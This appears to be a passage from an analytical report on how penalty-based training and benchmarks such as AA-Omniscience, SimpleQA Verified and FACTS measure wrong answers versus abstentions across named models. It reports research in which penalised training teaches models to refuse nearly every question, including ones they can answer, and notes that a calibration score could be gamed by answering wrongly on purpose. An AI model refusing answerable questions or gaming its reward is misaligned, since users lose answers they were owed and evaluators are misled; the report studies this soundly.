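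In the results with documents, the model trained with a penalty gave 7.8 points more right answers and 24.1 points fewer wrong ones than the untrained model. The copy trained only for accuracy gained 11.5 points in right answers, so that improvement came from practice on the questions. Compared with this copy, the model trained with the penalty gave 3.7 points fewer right answers and about 20 points fewer wrong ones. A comparison between released models can miss this without results for an accuracy-only version, which OpenAI has not published for o4-mini and gpt-5-thinking-mini.

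In *KARL*'s experiment, the penalty eliminated many more right answers. Compared with accuracy-only training, it reduced wrong answers by 32.2 points but also reduced right ones by 21.4. *KARL* attributes this to an "abstention trap". The training method, GRPO, has the model respond to each question several times and compares each response's score with the group's average. Early in training, many groups contain only wrong answers and abstentions. Abstentions always score above average in those groups, so the model learns to abstain widely before it has discovered which questions it could learn to answer. With small training batches of 64, the model ended up abstaining on every question. All its responses then got the same score, so comparing them gave the model nothing to learn from.

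*KARL*'s remedy is to make the reward for abstaining depend on the group of attempts. If at least one attempt was right, abstaining scores the same as a wrong answer. If every attempt failed, abstaining earns a full point. An earlier stage trains the model on half of the data with the accuracy-only reward, so it first learns to answer what it can.

This recovered 7.8 points of right answers compared with the simple penalty, but added 5.2 points of wrong ones. *KARL*'s method therefore scores higher than the simple version only when the scoring penalty for wrong answers is below 1.5. *KARL* describes its method as preserving accuracy, which is true compared with the untrained model, but the method gives 13.6 points fewer right answers than the accuracy-only copy.

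### The size of the reward for abstaining

Researchers often keep the penalty for a wrong answer at −1 and instead vary the reward *r* for abstaining. Answering then has an expected score of 2*p* − 1, which is higher than the score for abstaining only when *p* exceeds (1 + *r*)/2. The threshold is 50% for a reward of 0, 75% for a reward of 0.5, and 25% for a reward of −0.5.

Wei, Yang and colleagues tried all three on CRAG with documents. The right answers here follow from their published scores.

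| Reward for abstaining | Threshold | Right | Wrong | Withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

Raising the threshold from 25% to 50% reduced right answers by 1.1 points and wrong answers by 7.5 points. Raising it again to 75% reduced right answers by 6.1 points and wrong answers by only 3.6. Wei, Yang and colleagues call this excessive abstention and recommend a reward of 0.

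But they reached that verdict with a score that gives nothing for abstaining, which amounts to a 50% threshold. A model that follows a 75% threshold should withhold answers with a 50% to 75% chance of being right, and about 63% of the extra answers withheld at the last step would have been right. The model therefore behaved much as it was trained to. If abstentions also earn 0.5 in the final score, the model trained that way scores higher, 51.6 points to 49.2. Xing's objection is about the right answers lost through abstaining.

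The same reward for abstaining can affect two models very differently. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) gave IBM's small Granite model and Alibaba's Qwen3 4B the same training on medical questions. When the reward for abstaining was 0, Granite abstained on 78% of questions and got 15% right, while Qwen abstained on 16% and got 55.7% right. When the reward was 0.3, Granite abstained on every question, while Qwen still got 48.0% right and 10.3% wrong. The test had only about 100 questions, so differences of a few points mean little, but the gaps between these two models are far larger.

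Training can also fail in the opposite way, leaving a model that never abstains. Granite almost never said "I don't know" on open-ended math problems before training, so there were almost no abstentions to reward. After training at a reward of −0.25, it answered every problem and got 34% wrong. Jha and colleagues got it to abstain by first training it on examples of "I don't know", but its share of right answers then fell well below the untrained model's 49.6%.

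### When a penalty silences answers the model knows

For AI agents that search for information, *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) reports that a fixed reward of 0.05 for refusing led to refusals on 99.9% of questions. A model that refuses every question might have lost the ability to answer correctly, or might still have it. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, distinguished between these possibilities by forcing a trained model to answer.

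They trained Qwen2.5 1.5B on a mixture of questions it usually got right and questions it usually got wrong, with enough of the harder ones that answering everything would lose points. Then they tested it on 500 new questions of the easier kind. Within ten training steps, its median probability of answering fell from practically 100% to below 1% in all three runs, which cut its error rate to almost nothing. Its knowledge had hardly changed, since it still got 94% to 97% right when forced to answer.

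In a second set of runs, Che and colleagues removed the reward signal from the hard questions only, and the model kept answering the easy ones. Penalties for wrong answers to hard questions had therefore taught it not to answer questions it could answer.

The reason lies in how training adjusts the decision to answer. Let *a* be the model's probability of answering, *q* its chance of being right and λ the penalty. In Che and colleagues' analysis, the push toward or away from answering is proportional to:

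*a*(1 − *a*) × [(1 + λ)*q* − λ]

The part in brackets is the expected score for answering, which is positive for easy questions. But the model can't adjust *a* separately for each question, so errors on hard questions lower *a* for easy ones too. Once *a* is close to zero, the first part of the formula is too, and even an almost certain right answer does little to raise *a* again. Developers usually add a second term to keep a model near its original behavior, but Che and colleagues show that the standard version contains the same factor and so fades at the same time.

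The training log would look encouraging throughout, because the average score rises toward zero as the model stops losing points. A larger, 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 also stopped answering within ten steps. It gave almost no answers for about 6,000 more steps and then recovered, though Che and colleagues ran that experiment only once.

The model may not learn from the penalty that developers choose. GRPO divides each score by the spread of scores in its group. If a group contains one wrong answer and the rest are abstentions, a larger penalty increases the spread by the same proportion, so the division cancels the increase. The model then learns as if the penalty were 1, even if developers set it at 4.5 so that the model would answer only when it was at least 82% likely to be right. Training then encourages answers with a 50% to 82% chance of being right, which the model was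 meant to withhold.

TruthRL's results show that training with a penalty doesn't always make a model stop answering. Che and colleagues' analysis applies only if answering every question loses points on average, and they suggest that this probably wasn't the case with TruthRL's training data. Before training, Llama with documents got 48.8% of CRAG questions right and 43.5% wrong, so at a penalty of 1 its answers already earned points overall. In *KARL*'s experiment it started with 38.7% right and 55.3% wrong, and the penalty was far more harmful. If the questions were hard enough, most leading models would also start out losing points by answering everything. Che and colleagues count at least 33 of more than 36 models with negative scores on AA-Omniscience.

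Their solution is to stop training the model to abstain. It answers every question and also reports a confidence *c* between 0 and 1. The score adds a reward for being right to a term that is higher when the confidence is more accurate, 1 − (*Y* − *c*)<sup>2</sup>, where *Y* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The reward for being right has to be large enough to keep the model from answering wrongly on purpose. Without that reward, a model with a 30% chance of answering correctly would average 0.79 by reporting 0.3, but could score 1 by deliberately giving a wrong answer and reporting 0.

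The developer sets a threshold only after training, and the product hides answers with confidence below it. With this method, the small model's coverage rose from 47% to about 80% and its accuracy from 43% to 69%. One model could serve both a trivia game that shows every answer and a medical service that shows only answers with confidence above 90%, which would answer much of the objection about refusals. Che and colleagues added a small component that reads confidence from the model's internal state. They have not tested whether a model can learn to state its confidence as reliably in words.

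## AA-Omniscience: several developers' models under one penalty

In November 2025, two months after OpenAI's proposal, Jackson and colleagues at the testing firm Artificial Analysis released AA-Omniscience, a benchmark that subtracts a point for every wrong answer. It tests every model with the same questions, prompt and grader. At launch it covered 36 models, including ones from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI. Developers' announcements mostly compare a new model with its predecessor, so readers can rarely tell from them whether one company's models abstain more than another's.

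The 6,000 questions cover 42 topics in business, health, law, software engineering, science and the humanities. An automated system built on GPT-5 wrote them from professional and academic publications, reworded or removed ambiguous ones, and tested them on models from many developers to make sure they were hard. Jackson and colleagues wanted questions that only an expert in the field could answer, so the results, like SimpleQA's, are a poor guide to how often a chatbot errs in ordinary use. They acknowledge that questions written by GPT-5 may favor OpenAI's models.

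Models answer from memory, without search or other tools. The prompt instructs them to give only the answer, and says that admitting ignorance or asking for more context is better than answering wrong. It doesn't say how many points are deducted for a wrong answer. It also lacks the confidence threshold that OpenAI proposes including in prompts, so how cautious to be is left to each model.

Another model (Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash in the original version) gives each response one of four grades. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke in million Btu per short ton, and the reference answer is 24.8. A reply of "24.8" is correct, "25" is partly correct and "28.0" is incorrect. If the tested model replies that it isn't certain without checking a table, the response counts as not attempted.

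The AA-Omniscience grader is more lenient toward hedging than SimpleQA's. In one example from its instructions, the question is who first proposed a philosophical thought experiment. The sample reply admits to not knowing but suggests Alvin Goldman or Carl Ginet, and it is graded "not attempted" even though Ginet is correct. The grader is strict in other ways. It marks "1.5" incorrect when the reference answer is version 1.5.0 of a programming library, so some of the errors it counts are answers that many programmers would accept.

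The main score, called the Omniscience Index, is the number of right answers minus the number of wrong ones, as a percentage of all questions:

index = 100 × (right − wrong) / all questions

Abstentions and partly correct answers neither add nor subtract points. The index runs from −100 to 100, and a model scores zero if it gives as many wrong answers as right ones.

### Launch results

Only three of the 36 models scored above zero. Claude 4.1 Opus came first with 4.8, followed by GPT-5.1 and Grok 4. Claude 4.1 Opus led in law, software and the humanities, GPT-5.1 led in business, and Grok 4 led in health and science.

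Jackson and colleagues report each model's accuracy and its Omniscience hallucination rate, which is wrong answers divided by all responses that weren't correct. Multiplying the two published figures in the right way recovers the wrong answers as a share of all questions:

wrong = Omniscience hallucination rate × (1 − accuracy)

For GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting, that is 0.81 × 0.61, or 49%. The first two columns of figures in the table come from Jackson and colleagues, and the rest are calculated from them.

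| Model | Right | Omniscience hallucination rate | Wrong | Withheld or partly correct | Accuracy on attempted answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high) | 39% | 81% | 49% | 12% | 44% |
| Grok 4 | 39% | 64% | 39% | 22% | 50% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 48% | 31% | 33% | 54% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 26% | 22% | 62% | 42% |

The last column leaves out partly correct answers, which seem to be few. Haiku's right and wrong answers add up to 38% of the questions. It must be the model with the lowest attempt rate of the 36, 42%, since the next lowest is 65%. That leaves about 4% of its answers partly correct, and counting those as attempts would lower its accuracy on attempted questions from 42% to 38%.

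GPT-5 and Grok 4 got the same share right, but Grok 4 gave about 10 fewer wrong answers per 100 questions. Per 100 questions, Claude 4.1 Opus gave 3 fewer right answers than GPT-5 and about 19 fewer wrong ones. If GPT-5 had skipped questions at random until it answered as few as Opus, it would have got about 29% right and 37% wrong. Opus did more than 6 points better on both, a gap that answering fewer questions doesn't explain. The same comparison with Grok 4 gives Opus an advantage of about 3 points.

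Claude 4.5 Haiku, Anthropic's small model, had the lowest hallucination rate of all the models at launch. It was also the least accurate of these four on the questions it attempted. If GPT-5 had withheld more than half of its answers at random, so that it answered only as many questions as Haiku, it would have got about 17% of all questions right and 21% wrong, almost the same as Haiku. Its hallucination rate would have dropped from 81% to 25%, the lowest of all the models.

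Haiku's low hallucination rate isn't evidence of good judgment, because a better-informed model would have had the same rate if it had skipped questions at random. Haiku may not have skipped questions at random, though. A small model knows fewer facts, and Haiku might have got very few of the skipped questions right.

(The launch announcement by Jackson and colleagues gives Haiku's rate as 28% in one place and 26% in another, and their paper gives 26%. At 28%, Haiku would have got about 24% of the questions wrong, and its accuracy on attempted answers would have been about 40%.)

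Jackson and colleagues suggest that models like Haiku may suit work with search tools, since a model that recognizes what it doesn't know can look it up. That is a sensible reason to value abstention, although Haiku still gave more wrong answers than right ones. Jackson and colleagues also found that larger open models tended to be more accurate but didn't consistently have lower hallucination rates.

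### How readers misread the hallucination rate

The hallucination rate in AA-Omniscience is the percentage of questions a model answered wrongly among those it failed to get right. GPT-5's rate was 81%, but only 49% of all its responses were wrong, or 56% if abstentions and partly correct answers are left out.

The blog post *Bigger models are not the way* (arrowtsx.dev, 2026) claims in its tagline that GPT-5.5 hallucinates three times more than GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai. The claim is based on their Omniscience hallucination rates of 86% and 28%, which count wrong answers as a share of the questions a model didn't get right. GPT-5.5 got about 37% of all the questions wrong. GLM-5.2 would have given a third as many wrong answers only if it had got about 56% of the questions right, roughly as many as GPT-5.5. If it got 30% right, it got about 20% wrong, and GPT-5.5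 made a little under twice as many errors. The post explains the rate correctly later, in a passage about another model.

The rate can also move in the wrong direction. The following invented model starts with 50 right answers, 25 wrong ones and 25 abstentions.

| | Right | Wrong | Withheld | Error rate | Omniscience hallucination rate | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 50 | 25 | 25 | 25% | 50% | 25 |
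| It learns 20 answers it used to withhold | 70 | 25 | 5 | 25% | 83% | 45 |
| It withholds 25 of its right answers | 25 | 25 | 50 | 25% | 33% | 0 |

The model gives 25 wrong answers in every row. The Omniscience hallucination rate divides that number by the number of questions the model didn't answer correctly, so the rate rises when the model learns more. It falls when the model abstains on questions it could answer correctly, though such abstentions don't change OpenAI's error rate.

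The rate is most useful for comparing models with similar accuracy. GPT-5 and Grok 4 both got 39% right, so their rates have the same denominator, and the gap between 81% and 64% reflects a real difference in the number of wrong answers. Haiku and GPT-5 differ by 23 points in accuracy, so their rates are based on two very different sets of questions.

### Refusing every question

A program that declined all 6,000 questions would score zero on the index, which at launch would have put it fourth out of 36, ahead of GPT-5 and every Google model. Jackson and colleagues point this out, but reply that no model declined more than 58% of the questions.

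They also suggest that a future version could subtract half a point for a wrong answer instead of a full point. A model that answered every question and got half right would then score 25 instead of 0, while a program that refused every question would still score 0. The half-point penalty would give Claude 4.1 Opus and Grok 4 about 20 points each on the launch results, GPT-5 about 14 and Haiku about 5. All four would beat the program that refuses every question, and GPT-5 would overtake Haiku, which scores higher under the full penalty.

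The change to a half-point penalty sets the confidence threshold at 33%, so a model would gain by giving answers that are nearly twice as likely to be wrong as right. This fits poorly with a prompt that tells the model it is better to admit ignorance than to answer wrongly.

Fourth place for a silent program also makes some sense, because 33 of the 36 models gave more wrong answers than right ones on very hard questions. Someone who loses as much from a wrong answer as they gain from a right one would have been better off with no answers from those models. The oddity has faded as models have improved, and by September 2026 the leading models on Jackson and colleagues' leaderboard scored 43 and 44 on the original version of the test.

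A smaller penalty would not affect the hallucination rate, on which a model that refuses every question scores a perfect 0%. On the same September leaderboard, MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate, at 1%. As its name indicates, it has about one billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in which a model stores what it has learned, compared with the 3 trillion Elon Musk has given for Grok 4. A model that small can hold few expert facts, so it almost certainly reached 1% by declining nearly every question.

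Jackson and colleagues' main index, the Omniscience Index, avoids this problem because a model has to give right answers to score well. Artificial Analysis's broader Intelligence Index, which combines nine tests, counts the hallucination rate directly. In its October 2026 version, accuracy on AA-Omniscience makes up 10% of the total and one minus the hallucination rate makes up 5%. A model that refused every question would get all 5 points for its hallucination rate and none for accuracy. A model that answered every question and got half of them right would also get 5 points, all for accuracy. The Omniscience Index would also score these two models equally, at zero.

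### GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.20

By April 2026 OpenAI and xAI had moved in opposite directions. On Jackson and colleagues' leaderboard, GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning setting had the best accuracy of any model, 57%, and an index of 20. The index is accuracy minus the share of wrong answers, so GPT-5.5 answered 37% of the questions wrongly and abstained or gave a partly correct answer on only about 6%. xAI's Grok 4.20 had the lowest hallucination rate, 17%.

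The leaderboard's summary doesn't give Grok 4.20's accuracy, but its rankings put an upper limit on it. GPT-5.5 was third on the index with 20, so Grok 4.20 scored no more than 20. With a hallucination rate of 17%, it answered at most about 32% of the questions correctly, because 32 − 0.17 × 68 is about 20. It answered between 12% and 17% incorrectly and withheld an answer on at least 56%, if the few partly correct answers count as withheld.

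For every 100 questions, GPT-5.5 gave at least 25 more right answers than Grok 4.20 and at least 20 more wrong ones. With the benchmark's own penalty of 1 for each wrong answer, GPT-5.5 scored at least as high as Grok 4.20. With a penalty of 3, Grok 4.20 would score higher at almost any plausible accuracy.

Grok 4.20 was also at least 7 points less accurate than Grok 4 was in November. The share of questions it answered wrongly fell from 39% to 17% or less, but some of that reduction came with a loss of right answers. How well it chose which questions to skip depends on its missing accuracy figure. If it got more than about 21% of all questions right, the answers it attempted were more accurate than GPT-5.5's, which were right 61% of the time. If it got fewer right, GPT-5.5 could have matched it by skipping questions at random.

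OpenAI's later results show a clearer improvement. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) gives September figures for GPT-6 Astra and Google's new model on the same version of the test. The table shows the shares of wrong and withheld answers, calculated as before.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Withheld or partly correct | Accuracy on attempted answers | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high), November 2025 | 39% | 49% | 12% | 44% | −10 |
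| GPT-5.5 (xhigh), April 2026 | 57% | 37% | 6% | 61% | 20 |
| GPT-6 Astra (max), September 2026 | 63% | 19% | 18% | 77% | 43 |
| Gemini 4 Argon (high), September 2026 | 50% | 8% | 42% | 87% | 42 |

From GPT-5 to GPT-5.5, right answers rose by 18 points and wrong ones fell by 12. Abstention can't have contributed to that fall, because the newer model answered more of the questions. Any more recent text in its training would give it little advantage here, because fewer than 2% of the original questions depend on facts first published in 2025.

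From GPT-5.5 to GPT-6 Astra, wrong answers fell by another 18 points. Lower coverage accounts for about 4 of those points and higher accuracy on attempted answers for about 14. If GPT-5.5 had skipped enough questions at random to match GPT-6 Astra's coverage, it would have got about 50% right and 32% wrong. GPT-6 Astra got about 13 points more right and 13 points fewer wrong than that. It also gave more right answers than GPT-5.5 actually did, even though GPT-5.5 answered nearly everything. So GPT-6 Astra had learned more facts, or at least recalled more, and it also withheld more answers that would have been wrong. The testers ran the three OpenAI models at different reasoning settings, which may account for part of the gain.

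(More reasoning isn't always better on this test. In September GPT-6 Astra scored 44 at the "high" setting and 43 at the two settings above it.)

Gemini 4 Argon scored almost the same as GPT-6 Astra on the index, with 13 percentage points fewer right answers and about 11 points fewer wrong ones. Its accuracy was 5 points lower than that of Google's earlier Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, so its low hallucination rate, 15%, came partly from withholding answers. But Argon was good at selecting which answers to withhold. If GPT-6 Astra had withheld answers at random until it answered only as many questions as Argon, it would have got about 44% right and 13% wrong, compared with Argon's 50% and 8%. Argon scores higher than GPT-6 Astra when the penalty for a wrong answer is more than about 1.1 points, so it is the better choice for users who would penalize errors a little more heavily than the benchmark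 does.

### Version 1.1

In October 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced the question set with version 1.1, which has 3,000 questions. The firm removed old questions that had become too easy, and 600 that developers could have used in training since it published them in 2025. It also added new questions and corrected ambiguous or faulty ones. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna replaced the previous grader, and the Omniscience Index became the Net Score, which still subtracts one point for each wrong answer. Artificial Analysis warns against comparing the new scores directly with those from the first version.

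Gemini 4 Argon's hallucination rate fell from 15% to 4% between September and October, while its accuracy slipped from 50% to 48%. Its wrong answers therefore dropped from about 8% of all questions to 2%. A model that answers only when it is fairly sure makes few real mistakes, so questions with faulty reference answers can account for a large part of its apparent errors. Correcting those questions would lower Argon's rate far more than the rate of a model that guesses often. GPT-6 Astra's rate hardly changed (51% to 50%). The new grader may also have been more lenient with Argon, or Google may have updated the model.

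Artificial Analysis published the newest results in *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 28, 2026) and on its leaderboard, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. Gemini 4 Carbon is Google's successor to Argon, and Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 are Anthropic models. The published figures include at least two of accuracy, hallucination rate and score for each model, and any missing figure can be calculated from the other two.

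| Model | Right | Wrong | Withheld or partly correct | Accuracy on attempted answers | Omniscience hallucination rate | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 58% | 5% | 37% | 93% | 11% | 54 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (max) | 65% | 17% | 17% | 79% | 50% | 48 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (max) | 68% | 22% | 10% | 76% | 69% | 46 |
| Gemini 4 Argon (high) | 48% | 2% | 50% | 96% | 4% | 46 |

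A year earlier, the leading model had given almost as many wrong answers as right ones. Gemini 4 Carbon gave about twelve right answers for each wrong one, on questions chosen to be harder. It declined to answer more than a third of the questions, but that alone can't explain its result. If Claude Fable 5.1 had skipped questions at random until it answered as few as Carbon, it would have got about 47% right and 15% wrong. Carbon's share of right answers was almost 11 points higher than that, and its share of wrong answers almost 11 points lower.

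Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy on the leaderboard. Compared with Carbon, it gave 10 more right answers per 100 questions and about 17 more wrong ones. Carbon scores higher when the penalty for a wrong answer is above about 0.6 points. Under the half-point penalty that Jackson and colleagues suggested in 2025, Fable 5.1 would score 57, Claude Opus 5.5 just under 57 and Carbon 56, which reverses the order of the top three. These gaps are too small to mean much, because rounding alone could shift each score by half a point and chance could shift it by more.

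These totals don't show whether Fable 5.1 knows more than Carbon. Carbon withheld answers to about 37 questions in 100, and would have matched Fable 5.1's accuracy by answering just 10 of those correctly. The benchmark's prompt encourages models to admit ignorance, so accuracy depends partly on how readily they answer. A run in which every model had to give its best guess would help settle the comparison.

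The hallucination rate can be misleading even when comparing closely related models, such as Google's Argon and Carbon. The rate nearly tripled from Argon to Carbon, from 4% to 11%. But Carbon attempted about 13 more questions in every 100, and got 10 more right and only 2 or 3 more wrong. Argon is the better choice only for someone to whom a wrong answer does at least about four times as much harm as a right answer does good.

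## Gemini 3 Pro: more correct answers and few admissions of ignorance

Google released Gemini 3 Pro, the successor to Gemini 2.5 Pro, in November 2025. The launch post, *A new era of intelligence with Gemini 3* by chief executive Sundar Pichai and colleagues, cited a score of 72.1% on the SimpleQA Verified test as "great progress on factual accuracy". In December Google DeepMind reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had scored 54.5% on the same test. It also reported that the new model's error rate was 55% lower on FACTS Search and 35% lower on FACTS Parametric, two of the company's own factuality benchmarks.

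On AA-Omniscience, however, Gemini 3 Pro had a hallucination rate of 88% at launch, no better than its predecessor's. These results are compatible because they use different denominators. Both are consistent with a model that answers many more questions correctly but almost never declines to answer the others.

### SimpleQA Verified

Google researchers cut OpenAI's SimpleQA from 4,326 questions to 1,000 to create *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025). The original is repetitive, with 119 questions about the founding dates of Colombian towns. The researchers allowed only one question per source page, removed near-duplicates and balanced the topics and types of answer. They also dropped questions sourced from websites that restrict use by AI companies. After correcting or removing questions on which sources disagreed, they kept the 1,000 hardest.

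They also changed the grading. Many numerical questions now have a small range of accepted answers, so 8,333 counts as correct when the reference figure is 8,282. A reply that lists several candidates without choosing one counts as an abstention. The changes roughly canceled out for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which scored 55.1 on the old test and 55.6 on the new one. This main score combines overall accuracy with accuracy on attempted questions.

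In Haas and colleagues' results, Gemini 2.5 Pro got 55.3% right, abstained on 1.1% and got 43.6% wrong. Google didn't publish an abstention rate for Gemini 3 Pro, but the model got 72.1% right, so it got at most 27.9% wrong. The error rate therefore fell by at least 15 points or so, and accuracy on attempted answers rose from 55.9% to at least 72.1%. Chance could move each score by about 3 points, far less than the gain.

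Gemini 2.5 Pro already answered almost every question, so nearly all of Gemini 3 Pro's additional correct answers must be to questions that the older model got wrong. Gemini 3 Pro can't have gained much by guessing more often.

Google could have accidentally trained the new model on some of the test questions, because OpenAI published SimpleQA in October 2024 and Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) gives the model's knowledge cutoff as January 2025. But Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy rose by a similar amount on AA-Omniscience, where 90% of the questions were private, so leaked questions probably don't explain most of the improvement.

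### What counts as an error in the FACTS suite

Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *The FACTS Leaderboard*, describe the suite's four benchmarks:

- Parametric has 2,104 short questions that models answer from memory, such as who played harmonica on the theme song of *The Rockford Files* (Tommy Morgan). Wikipedia contains every answer, but none of five open models got these questions right.
- Search has 1,884 questions that usually take several steps, such as naming the earliest film written by the creator of *The Sopranos*. Every model uses the same web search tool.
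- Multimodal has about 1,500 questions about images.
- Grounding asks for long answers based only on a document that comes with the question.

Google DeepMind's announcement doesn't define "error rate", but the published accuracies confirm that the rate includes abstentions as well as false answers. On Search, accuracy rose from 63.9% to 83.8%, so the share of questions not answered correctly fell from 36.1% to 16.2%, a reduction of 55%. On Parametric, accuracy rose from 63.2% to 76.4%, so the same share fell from 36.8% to 23.6%, a reduction of 36%, which is about what Google announced.

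Cheng and colleagues also report abstentions, which they call hedging, and accuracy on attempted questions. The table's share of wrong answers is 100% minus the shares of right answers and abstentions. On Parametric, this share may include a few answers that the grader couldn't decide on.

| Test and model | Right | Wrong | Withheld | Accuracy on attempted answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parametric, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.2% | 34.9% | 1.9% | 64.5% |
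| Parametric, Gemini 3 Pro | 76.4% | 22.2% | 1.4% | 77.6% |
| Search, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.9% | 23.5% | 12.6% | 73.1% |
| Search, Gemini 3 Pro | 83.8% | 11.8% | 4.4% | 87.6% |

Google's definition makes almost no difference on Parametric, because neither model abstained much. Wrong answers alone also fell by 36%. On Search, wrong answers fell by half, slightly less than the announced 55%. Of the 20-point improvement there, about 12 points came from fewer wrong answers and 8 from fewer abstentions.

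Gemini 3 Pro is still clearly better than its predecessor when only attempted answers are counted. On Search, answering more questions would by itself have added 1.6 points of wrong answers, but higher accuracy on attempted answers removed 13.3 points. Gemini 3 Pro also ran slightly fewer searches per question than its predecessor, 3.4 against 3.6, so the improvement didn't come from searching more.

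The choice of questions may slightly exaggerate the gain on Search. Cheng and colleagues removed every question that Gemini 2.5 Flash, a smaller relative of Gemini 2.5 Pro, could answer without searching. Models of the same generation probably know many of the same facts, so this filter may have lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's score more than Gemini 3 Pro's. For Parametric, they filtered the questions with open models to avoid favoring or penalizing the commercial models under test.

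Google's definition matters much more when one model abstains often and another doesn't. On Parametric, OpenAI's o3 got 57.0% right and GPT-5 got 55.7%, so GPT-5 has the higher error rate by Google's definition. But GPT-5 abstained on 13.3% of the questions and o3 on 1.9%, so GPT-5 gave about 31 wrong answers per 100 questions and o3 gave about 41.

GPT-5 mini is a more extreme case. It abstained on two thirds of the Parametric questions, got 16.0% right and got about 16.4% wrong. By Google's definition its error rate is 84%, against 24% for Gemini 3 Pro, even though it made fewer false statements. Gemini 3 Pro is much more useful to someone who can check its answers, but a reader who takes "error" to mean a false answer would wrongly conclude that it gave fewer of them than GPT-5 mini.

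### Grounding and images

In its announcement, Google DeepMind singled out the two benchmarks with the largest gains. But accuracy on Grounding fell from 74.2% to 69.0%, well outside the margin of error of about 2 points on each score, so errors by Google's own definition rose by 20%. Average accuracy across all four benchmarks rose from 62.1% to 68.8%, so the average error rate fell by about 18%.

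Two language models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5, grade the Grounding answers. They mark an answer inaccurate if it contains even one claim that the document doesn't support. They also fail answers that dodge the request. For example, if someone asks for the main advantages and disadvantages of wind energy and the model replies only that it is clean and renewable but has some challenges, the reply gets no credit, even though the document supports it.

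Models therefore can't raise their Grounding scores by being vague. But Cheng and colleagues don't report how many answers failed for each reason, so Gemini 3 Pro may have made more unsupported claims or given more inadequate answers. The launch post describes its responses as concise, and some may have had too little detail to pass, though there are no published figures to test this.

The graders also make many mistakes. On 320 answers that people had rated, Gemini 2.5 Flash matched the human ratings 76% of the time and GPT-5 72%. Calling every answer accurate would have matched them 79% of the time. Cheng and colleagues chose these graders because they were better than most at catching unsupported answers, though they also rejected more good ones. The same graders scored both Gemini models, so their mistakes don't obviously explain the drop.

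Multimodal accuracy barely changed, from 46.9% to 46.1%, with a margin of error of 3.6 points. To pass, an answer must include enough of the essential facts on a list written by people, and it must not contradict the list, the image or common knowledge. In one example, a model's description of a mural included all four essential facts but failed because it described the artist's signature as white and on the painting, when the name was in black below it.

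On questions about images, Gemini 3 Pro included enough essential facts in 68.4% of its answers, compared with 59.9% for GPT-5. But 43% of Gemini 3 Pro's answers contained a contradiction, compared with 35% of GPT-5's. Gemini 3 Pro thus gave more of the information people wanted but also made more false statements. Gemini 2.5 Pro had nearly the same balance of wanted information and false statements.

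### The 88% hallucination rate

The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported the launch results on AA-Omniscience. Gemini 3 Pro got 53% of the questions right, 14 points more than the previous best model. Its hallucination rate, the share of the remaining questions that it answered wrongly, was 88%, so it answered about 41% of all questions wrongly (0.88 × 0.47). In total, it attempted about 94% of the questions and got 56% of those right.

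By March 2026 Jackson and colleagues had published more precise figures for Google's models, all measured on the original 6,000 questions. "Low" and "high" are settings for how much Gemini 3 Pro reasons before it answers.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Withheld or partly correct | Accuracy on attempted answers | Omniscience hallucination rate | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 39.0% | 53.3% | 7.7% | 42% | 87% | −14 |
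| Gemini 3 Pro (low) | 47.1% | 44.9% | 8.0% | 51% | 85% | 2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (high) | 55.9% | 40.1% | 4.0% | 58% | 91% | 16 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 55.3% | 22.3% | 22.4% | 71% | 50% | 33 |

At the high setting, Gemini 3 Pro gave 1,014 more right answers than Gemini 2.5 Pro and 792 fewer wrong ones. The older model had given no answer or only a partial one to 462 questions. Even if Gemini 3 Pro got all of those right, at least 552 of its extra right answers were to questions that Gemini 2.5 Pro had got wrong.

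With Gemini 3 Pro, wrong answers fell by a quarter, but the number of questions the model didn't get right fell even faster, from 3,660 to 2,646. The hallucination rate, which is the share of those questions that the model answered wrongly, therefore rose from 87% to 91%.

Google's results show the same behavior. On FACTS Parametric, Gemini 3 Pro failed to answer 23.6% of the questions correctly, including 22.2% that it got wrong, so its hallucination rate under Omniscience's formula would be 94%. Gemini 2.5 Pro's would be 95%. The same results therefore support both Google's claim of about 35% fewer errors and a hallucination rate above 90%.

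The Decoder reported that Artificial Analysis drew a similar conclusion at launch, finding that Gemini 3 Pro had more factual knowledge but was just as prone to give a wrong answer instead of admitting uncertainty. Gemini 3 Pro gave more right answers and fewer wrong ones than Gemini 2.5 Pro, so it scores higher under any penalty for errors. But when it didn't get a question right, it abstained or gave a partly correct answer only about one time in eleven, although the benchmark's prompt encourages admitting ignorance.

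Part of the gain depends on reasoning. Gemini 3 Pro gave about 9 fewer right answers and 5 more wrong ones per 100 questions at the low reasoning setting than at the high one. Even at the low setting, it gave more right answers and fewer wrong ones than Gemini 2.5 Pro.

### Gemini 3.1 Pro

Google's next model improved in a different way, by hallucinating less. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview* (2026), published in February, listed this among the biggest gains over Gemini 3 Pro. The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* reported that the hallucination rate fell by 38 percentage points.

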